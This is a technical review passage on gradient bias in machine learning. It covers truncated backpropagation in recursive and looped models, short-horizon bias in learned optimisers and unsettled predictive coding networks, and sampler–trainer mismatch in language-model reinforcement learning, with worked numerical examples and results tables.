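Passing the gradient through more updates is not always better. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a recursive model to fill in the missing operators of an arithmetic expression, given its numbers and its value. They kept the forward computation at four cycles, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update, and varied only which updates the gradient passed through.

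| Gradient passes through | Updates included | Accuracy, values in the training range | Accuracy, larger values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two cycles, both low-level updates in each | 6 of 12 | 96.34% | 71.16% |
| Last three cycles, one low-level update in each | 6 of 12 | 99.60% | 17.88% |

Of the eight settings that Shakhvalieva and colleagues tried, the first did best on larger values, ahead of both very short gradients and full backpropagation. The two settings in the table include the same number of updates, so the length of the gradient can't explain the difference between them. The setting that generalised badly was more accurate within the training range, so it is hard to attribute the result to a better approximation of the true gradient. The result may instead reflect which of several possible solutions training found. The experiment ran each setting once, all with the same random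 seed, so it does not measure how much the results vary by chance.

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with random hidden states by backpropagating through only the final transition of each supervision step. During training, both this truncated objective and the full variational bound improved steadily on Sudoku-Extreme and the eight queens puzzle. The bias from truncation therefore did not make the full bound worse on these tasks, but the steady improvement does not show how close training came to the best parameters for that bound.

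### Looped language models

Huang, Shi and colleagues found that truncation can help create the fixed points that the theory assumes. They studied looped language models, which apply the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. They trained models of 100 million parameters with exactly 5 loops, then measured perplexity with 5 and 64 loops.

| Backpropagation | Perplexity with 5 loops | Perplexity with 64 loops | Change |
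|---|---|---|---|
| Through all five loops | 20.62 | 26.09 | +26.5% |
| Through the last two loops | 22.29 | 22.71 | +1.9% |

The results were similar when the state started at zero instead of random values. Full backpropagation can give each loop its own role in a five-step computation, and loops beyond the fifth then disrupt the result. With truncation, the last two loops must turn whatever state they receive into a good prediction. Huang, Shi and colleagues argue that this favours states that further loops leave unchanged.

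But truncation made the model about 8 per cent worse at the depth used in training. Truncation also depended on adding the input again at every loop. In a separate pair of runs without this, later loops could get information about the input only from the state left by the first three loops, and truncated training gave those three loops no gradient for preserving it. Perplexity with five loops was 39.85 after full backpropagation and 1,046 after truncation.

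Varying the number of loops during training can also produce the fixed points. The table below gives perplexities for models with 400 million parameters, trained with random depths averaging five. The top row is for the one-step gradient.

| Loops in the gradient | Perplexity with 5 loops | Perplexity with 64 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.23 | 15.12 |
| 2 | 13.97 | 13.85 |
| 3 | 13.46 | 13.30 |
| 4 | 13.33 | 13.19 |
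| All | 13.25 | 13.09 |

All these models, including the one trained with full backpropagation, could run for 64 loops without getting worse. Truncating backpropagation to one loop raised perplexity by 15 per cent, but backpropagating through four loops worked almost as well as backpropagating through all of them. Truncation had no advantage in creating fixed points when random depths already created them.

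The effect of applying the gradient formula only at the final state depended on the stage of training. Huang, Shi and colleagues tried a two-term series that used the Jacobian at that state for both terms. Training from scratch collapsed at all five learning rates they tested, because no fixed point existed yet. Ordinary truncated backpropagation, which uses the Jacobians at the states the model visited, trained stably from the start.

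The final-state formula worked much better on a trained model with 1.6 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, the program saved the final states it reached while generating answers and computed a five-term series at those states instead of rerunning all the loops. Accuracy rose from 40.6 to 61.7 per cent, compared with 63.2 for full backpropagation, and computing the gradient took half as long. The 1.5-point gap was no larger than the difference between two runs with nearly identical gradients.

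### Optimisers trained on short runs

The inner loop can itself be a training run. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that calculates another network's parameter updates, replacing a hand-designed rule such as Adam. Researchers train the optimiser by applying it to practice problems and changing its parameters to reduce the resulting loss. Real training takes thousands of steps or more, so they often measure the loss after far fewer.

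Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this favours learning rates that are much too small. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is ½w₁² + 0.005w₂², which is steep in w₁ and nearly flat in w₂. Let w₁ start at its best value of 0 and w₂ at 10, and let the gradient for w₁ contain random noise of variance 1. The table gives the expected loss for two learning rates.

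| Steps | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 | 0.412 | 0.167 |

The higher rate immediately adds noise to w₁, while its benefit for w₂ takes longer to appear. A program that evaluates only the next ten steps therefore selects 0.01. Almost all the loss that remains after 1,000 steps at the higher rate is noise, and gradually reducing the rate over another 50 steps can lower the loss to 0.009.

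Wu, Ren and colleagues proved that in their quadratic model, looking one step ahead is enough if there is no noise or if every direction has the same curvature and noise. Neural network training usually has both noise and very uneven curvature. In their experiments, even a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates that were several orders of magnitude too small. The bias does not arise in applications where the real training run is also short.

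Even if the practice run has its full length, cutting the gradient into short windows can cause the same error. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) tuned Adam's learning rate over 10,000 steps on a small image classifier. The rate started close to the best value, but training with short windows lowered it and made the final loss worse. The sum of the truncated gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient. Early windows pointed to a much higher rate and later windows to a slightly lower one, but the windows left out the effect of early updates on the rest of the run.

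Long windows can instead make the derivative extremely large. Each step multiplies it by a matrix, and if each multiplication enlarges it by 10 per cent, 1,000 steps enlarge it by a factor of about 10⁴¹. Metz and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimiser's parameters and combining two unbiased estimates of the gradient. They gave more weight to the estimate with the lower variance, because the two variances could differ by as much as 20 orders of magnitude.

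Removing the bias does not always improve the result much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared differentiating over short horizons with differentiating through entire training runs, which were deliberately shortened. Using the entire run gave substantially better final performance on small tabular datasets, but the methods performed much more alike on clothing images. The paper suggests that, on harder problems, training may still get stuck in local optima of similar quality.

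Current learned optimisers can use an unbiased estimator that works on short segments and carries information from one segment to the next. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue that training still favours short runs, because every practice problem restarts from random parameters and the optimiser practises mostly on early steps. An unbiased gradient does not correct this imbalance, which comes from the choice of practice runs.

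Their method saves the state with the lowest loss in each run and often starts the next run from there. Used alone, this made training unstable, so the optimiser first imitates a hand-designed one and gradually takes over. The best optimiser outperformed carefully tuned AdamW and Muon, two standard hand-designed optimisers, when training language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion parameters.

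### Predictive coding networks that have not settled

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy measures the squared prediction errors. Training fixes the input and the correct output, then adjusts the activities in between to reduce the energy. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the weight update as a single step taken after these activities reach a fixed point.

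When the activities have settled at a minimum of the energy, the weight update needs no matrix inverse. The energy's derivative with respect to the activities is zero there, so the small shift in activities caused by a small weight change has no first-order effect on the energy. The program can therefore hold the activities constant and still get the exact gradient of the settled energy. If it stops before the activities settle, that derivative is not zero and the gradient is biased.

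A chain with one unit in each of five layers shows how uneven the result can be. Every weight is 1, the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. A forward pass sets every activity to 1, so at first the whole error is at the output. Each inference step then moves each inner activity by 0.1 times the difference between the error above it and its own error.

| Layer | Error after 4 steps | Error after 20 steps | Settled error |
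|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.183 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.297 | 0.2 |
| 5 (output) | 0.701 | 0.380 | 0.2 |

Each weight update is proportional to the error in its layer. After four steps, the first layer's update is 2,000 times too small, while the output layer's is more than three times too large.

*Error Highways* (2026) describes this effect in deep networks. The error travels back one layer per step, and its first contribution is multiplied at each layer by λ, which is kept small so that inference stays stable. Deeper networks also take longer to reach equilibrium, so inference with a fixed number of steps often stops well before that point, and the early layers stay close to their starting values.

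*Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) speeds up inference by starting closer to the fixed point, which reduces the number of steps needed. Knowing when to stop is harder, because the usual convergence criterion can be satisfied while the activities are still far from a solution, as *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* points out.

Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, traced the poor performance of deep predictive coding networks partly to errors that differ exponentially between layers during weight updates. They reweighted the layers during inference to spread the energy more evenly, and changed the weight update to reduce the build-up of errors in deeper layers. These changes greatly improved image classification in networks with more than seven layers, making them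 about as accurate as similar networks trained by backpropagation.

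## Language-model reinforcement learning with mismatched samplers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, so the inner loop consists of sampling from the model. Unlike a short Markov chain, a language model can produce an exact sample in one pass, token by token. But the program that generates the samples computes slightly different probabilities from the program that calculates the update, so the samples come from an approximation of the model being trained.

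Training repeats four steps:

1. The sampler writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The trainer computes the gradient and updates the parameters.
4. The trainer copies the new parameters to the sampler.

The sampler and trainer are separate programs because the sampler must write one token at a time, while the trainer can process a whole finished answer at once. Sampling takes about 70 per cent of the training time (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *QaRL*), so engineers optimise the sampler heavily for speed. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, of two widely used programs loaded with the same parameters, one could give a token a probability of 1 while the other gave it 0.

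### Why the same parameters give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Code for multiplying matrices may group its additions differently depending on how many requests it processes together. The trainer and sampler process text in batches of different shapes, so they often add the same numbers in a different order.

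The size of each rounding error depends on the number format. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.0010. Quantisation, which stores numbers in as few as four bits to speed up the sampler, causes much larger differences. A sampler can also be stale, meaning it still uses parameters from before the latest updates.

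Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences, because each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, and a tiny difference can change which ones it picks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the log-probabilities from two programs at 6,000 positions in generated text. The programs differed by more than 0.5 on 0.003 per cent of the log-probabilities in a model without experts and 9.87 per cent in a mixture-of-experts model, where they picked different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. Even where they picked the same experts in every layer, 4.51 per cent of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, possibly because the programs had picked different experts earlier in the answer.

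### An update from a reward that teaches nothing

Let p(y) be the trainer's probability for answer y, and R(y) the reward. The aim is to raise the average reward, Σ p(y)R(y). Because ∇p = p ∇log p, its gradient is

Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y).

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by drawing answers and averaging R ∇log p. But the sampler draws answers with probability q(y), so the average update is

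Σ q(y) R(y) ∇log p(y),

and the bias is Σ (q(y) − p(y)) R(y) ∇log p(y).

A constant reward makes the bias easy to see. If every answer earns a reward of 1, no change in the parameters can raise the average, so the exact gradient is zero. Suppose an answer is a single token, A or B, and the only parameter z is the trainer's log-odds of A. The derivative of log p is then 1 − p(A) for A and −p(A) for B. If the trainer gives A a probability of 0.5 and the sampler gives it 0.6, the average update is

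0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Training therefore makes A more likely although B is just as good.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) splits the average update at each token into a drift and a signal. The drift is the average reward times the sampler's average of ∇log p, and the signal is the covariance between the reward and ∇log p. If only A is correct in the example, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, of which 0.06 is drift and 0.24 is signal. The exact gradient is 0.25.

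With positive rewards, the drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler. Suppose the reward is constant and the sampler's error always adds 0.405 to the log-odds of A, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.6. If the sampler stayed fixed at 0.6, the drift would be fairly harmless, because the trainer's probability of A would rise to 0.6 and stay there. But the sampler receives the trainer's new parameters after each update, so its probability of A stays above the trainer's, and the trainer's keeps rising. With a step size of 0.1, the trainer's probability reaches 0.9 after about 370 updates and 0.99 after about 3,200.

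Marek and Ryabinin trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and added a slight error to the sampler's parameters. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable if the sampler never received new parameters. When it did receive them, these rewards gave the least stable training of the three reward schemes they tried.

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same question from each answer's reward, so that better answers have positive rewards and worse ones negative. This reduces the trainer's drift towards the sampler but doesn't remove it. When a half-written answer is likely to score well, its expected reward is still positive after the subtraction, so the drift at its next token pulls the trainer towards the sampler.

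### Weights that restore the right average

Importance sampling multiplies each sample's contribution by p/q. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 and B gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With a constant reward, the average update is then

0.6 × 0.833 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.

This works for any reward, because q × (p/q) = p.

The weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Random errors partly cancel, but not enough for long answers. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then 10,000 weighted answers of 1,000 tokens each are about as informative as 4,100 unweighted ones. If each answer has 10,000 tokens instead, the whole set is about as informative as a single unweighted answer.

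In practice, people therefore accept some bias. Token-level weighting uses only the ratio for the current token, which varies much less, but it does not correct for how often the sampler produces the preceding text. If the sampler writes some opening twice as often as the trainer would, every update after it gets twice the weight it should. This kind of error can grow with the length of the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Precision* that without any weighting, the gradient's error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length.

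Practitioners also commonly cap large weights or discard the samples that have them. A constant reward of 1 should produce an average update of zero. The table shows the average update it produces when the cap is 2.

| Treatment of the samples | Token A: trainer 0.5, sampler 0.6 | Token A: trainer 0.01, sampler 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | +0.1 | −0.0090 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 0 |
| Weights truncated at 2 | 0 | −0.0079 |
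| Samples with weights above 2 discarded | 0 | −0.0099 |

In the last column, A should have a weight of 10. Truncation removes only 12 per cent of the bias, and discarding samples makes the bias larger than it would be with no weights. A's probability rises when A is sampled, but the sampler picks it too rarely. Unless those few samples get a large enough weight, training makes A even rarer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed cap also truncates the wrong tokens. Suppose the sampler's log-odds for a token are 1 lower than the trainer's. The ratio p/q of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 2.55 if p is 0.1, but only 1.02 if p is 0.99. A cap of 2 truncates only the first, although the difference in log-odds is the same. Their own cap is 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which falls from 3.07 at p = 0.1 to 1.02 at p = 0.99. Apart from a small adjustment for tokens that are almost certain, it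 truncates any token whose log-odds are more than about 1.2 lower in the sampler than in the trainer.

Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, removes the drift without using ratios. It subtracts the sampler's average of ∇log p from each sample's ∇log p. In the first column of the table, that average is 0.1, so A contributes 0.4 instead of 0.5 and B contributes −0.6 instead of −0.5. The average update is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The exact calculation needs the sampler's probability for every possible token, which could take 20 terabytes for one batch, but the 128 most probable tokens were enough in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments.

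They compared the methods by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with increasingly coarse samplers. When the sampler used 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps. When they also reduced the sampler's stored record of earlier tokens to four bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 per cent accuracy and truncated weights reached 51 per cent. In the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30 per cent, truncated weights reached 12 per cent, and every other method stayed below 5 per cent.

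### Higher precision

A simpler remedy is to make the sampling and training programs agree more closely. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched both programs from BF16 to FP16. In long answers, this made the mismatch about 24 times smaller, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two programs assign to the whole answer.

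The test of the effect on training used 1,460 mathematics questions that a small model had answered correctly in 20 to 80 per cent of 40 attempts. Because the model could already solve each question some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100 per cent. The first two rows give results from two training libraries.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Result |
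|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-answer weights, large ones discarded | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with exact weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

The original model did about equally well on contest questions in either format, so the improvement did not come from better answers at the start. In a separate test, Qi, Liu and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the sampler in 32-bit precision. Training was also stable in this setup, which supports their explanation, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

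FP16 can't represent numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small ones to zero. Trainers usually avoid this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing gradients. Gu and colleagues tried this with a quantised sampler, but their gradients still failed, so they kept the main copy of the parameters in BF16.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit from FP16 in mixture-of-experts models. They trained three models on school mathematics questions and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, over three training runs.

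| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token weights with a fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Tokens outside a fixed range discarded | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

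These results suggest that higher precision doesn't ensure that the two programs select the same experts. Qi, Liu and colleagues did get better results with FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, but they used different training data and corrected the weights in both formats. The uncorrected models in the table also ended above their starting accuracy, so this experiment provides little evidence about preventing collapse. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the best method scored 1.3 points higher than no correction, and individual runs varied by about a point.

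The choice of which weights to truncate mattered much more. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the probability-dependent cap, but accuracy fell to 8.88 per cent. Raising very small weights as well as capping large ones lowered accuracy to 6.01 per cent.

### A sampler with no mismatch

In these comparisons, changing the number format also changes the trainer's rounding, and weighting changes the objective. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch with a sampler, VeXact, whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

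The first experiment used the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch of answers, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With a standard sampler, training improved until step 280. The average training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the reward on mathematics contest problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. Training a smaller model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact.

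The second experiment used GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and limits the effect of large changes in this ratio. The old probability can come from the trainer or the sampler. With the standard sampler, the training reward fell in both cases. When the trainer's probabilities were used, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the sampler's were used, it dropped to about 0.4. With VeXact, where the trainer and sampler give identical probabilities, the reward stayed around 0.93. Runs with other random seeds and another model gave similar results.

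If the old probability comes from the trainer, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so it can't correct for the mismatch. Using the sampler's probability corrects the weight, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's calculation, and an update that improves the trainer's policy may not improve the sampler's. During the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction implied by the reward, compared with none when using VeXact.

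The study then tried several corrections with the standard sampler. The one that came closest to VeXact truncated the token weights and also discarded whole answers whose total mismatch was too large. This combination needs two thresholds, which are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison. Code that ensures exact agreement is also slower, by about a factor of two on average according to Gu and colleagues. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that aligning the two programs often requires a particular training program or model design.

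### Training in the sampler's arithmetic

Gu and colleagues kept the fast sampler and changed the trainer to match it. The sampler stores each weight in four bits, so the trainer rounds its weights the same way and uses the same kind of low-precision multiplication when it computes probabilities. It then computes gradients at higher precision and applies them to an unrounded copy of the weights, because many updates would be too small to change a four-bit number. The sampler's and trainer's probabilities still don't match exactly, so the method also reweights the samples.

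The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Both programs in BF16 | Only the sampler in four bits | Matched trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 21.0 | 34.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| 7 billion | 33.4 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| 8 billion | 36.6 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| 30 billion, with experts | 34.8 | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

With the trainer matched to the sampler, each training step on the largest model was 1.3 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 1.4 times as fast when only the sampler used four bits. Matching kept most of the speedup and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

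The last column also includes a change to the training objective. Quantised samplers sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text in long answers, mostly in wrong ones. These tokens have very low probabilities, so a small change can greatly alter the ratio of new to old probability. Adding 0.03 multiplies a probability of 0.02 by 2.5, but one of 0.77 by only 1.04. The new objective compares whole answers and leaves out wrong ones whose probability has risen or fallen too much. Matching the trainer to the sampler did not always prevent training from collapsing under an older objective.

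### Cause or symptom

Zhang and colleagues question whether the mismatch is a fixed numerical fault that triggers training failure. The accuracy of their four-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. Of the weighting methods they tried, only truncated token weights prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed the collapse but made it worse.

They then reduced the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ without changing the programs or the number format, and the mismatch stayed much smaller. They infer that the size of the mismatch depends on where training takes the parameters, and suspect that late in training the parameters enter regions where small rounding errors have large effects. The average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 around step 100, so they used this jump as an early warning. Their schedule halves the learning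 rate at intervals based on when the jump occurs, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. On models with four and eight billion parameters, the schedule kept the mismatch small and raised peak accuracy.

The VeXact experiments are stronger evidence about the cause, because they changed only the sampler and the collapse disappeared. The mismatch therefore helped cause the collapse in those runs. The learning-rate result is compatible with this, since a smaller step also reduces the effect of each biased update. A mismatch that biases the updates can also grow as those updates change the parameters.

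Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe such a feedback loop in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*. They found that once training became unstable, neither restoring an earlier saved version of the model nor changing the training data prevented the collapse.

It is still unclear how much mismatch a long training run can tolerate. Marek and Ryabinin expect a mild mismatch to do the same damage as a severe one, only later. They could not train for long enough to test this, so they used severe mismatches in short runs.

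### The deployment gap

Even an unbiased policy gradient maximises the average reward of the trainer's model, while users usually get answers from a program like the sampler. Qi, Liu and colleagues call the resulting drop in reward the deployment gap. Suppose a model answers two questions. The correct answer is A for the first and B for the second, and the model's log-odds of A are z + 1 on the first and z − 1 on the second. In the trainer, average accuracy is highest at z = 0, where it is 73.1 per cent. If the sampler adds 0.405 to the log-odds, its accuracy with the same parameters is 72.4 per cent. The sampler would be most accurate at z = −0.405, but training with importance weights leads to z = 0.

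In the BF16 experiment, the whole-answer weights corrected most of the bias, but the model scored 34 per cent on a mathematics contest, compared with 39 per cent for FP16. Qi, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the deployment gap. The weights also varied so much that training was slow, which could explain part of the difference.

Higher precision and VeXact reduce the deployment gap by making the programs agree. Gu and colleagues' matched trainer also reduces it, as long as users get the four-bit model. It fits the parameters to the program in use, as does training through the solver that will make the predictions.

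Score centering may also help. In the earlier example where only A is correct, it gives an update of 0.24, which is the exact gradient of the sampler's average reward if a change in z shifts both programs' log-odds equally. Marek and Ryabinin list this reliance on the sampler's probabilities as a limitation. It is one when the sampler is stale, because nobody intends to deploy the old parameters. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampler only every 64 steps, score centering worked better combined with truncated or masked weights than alone.
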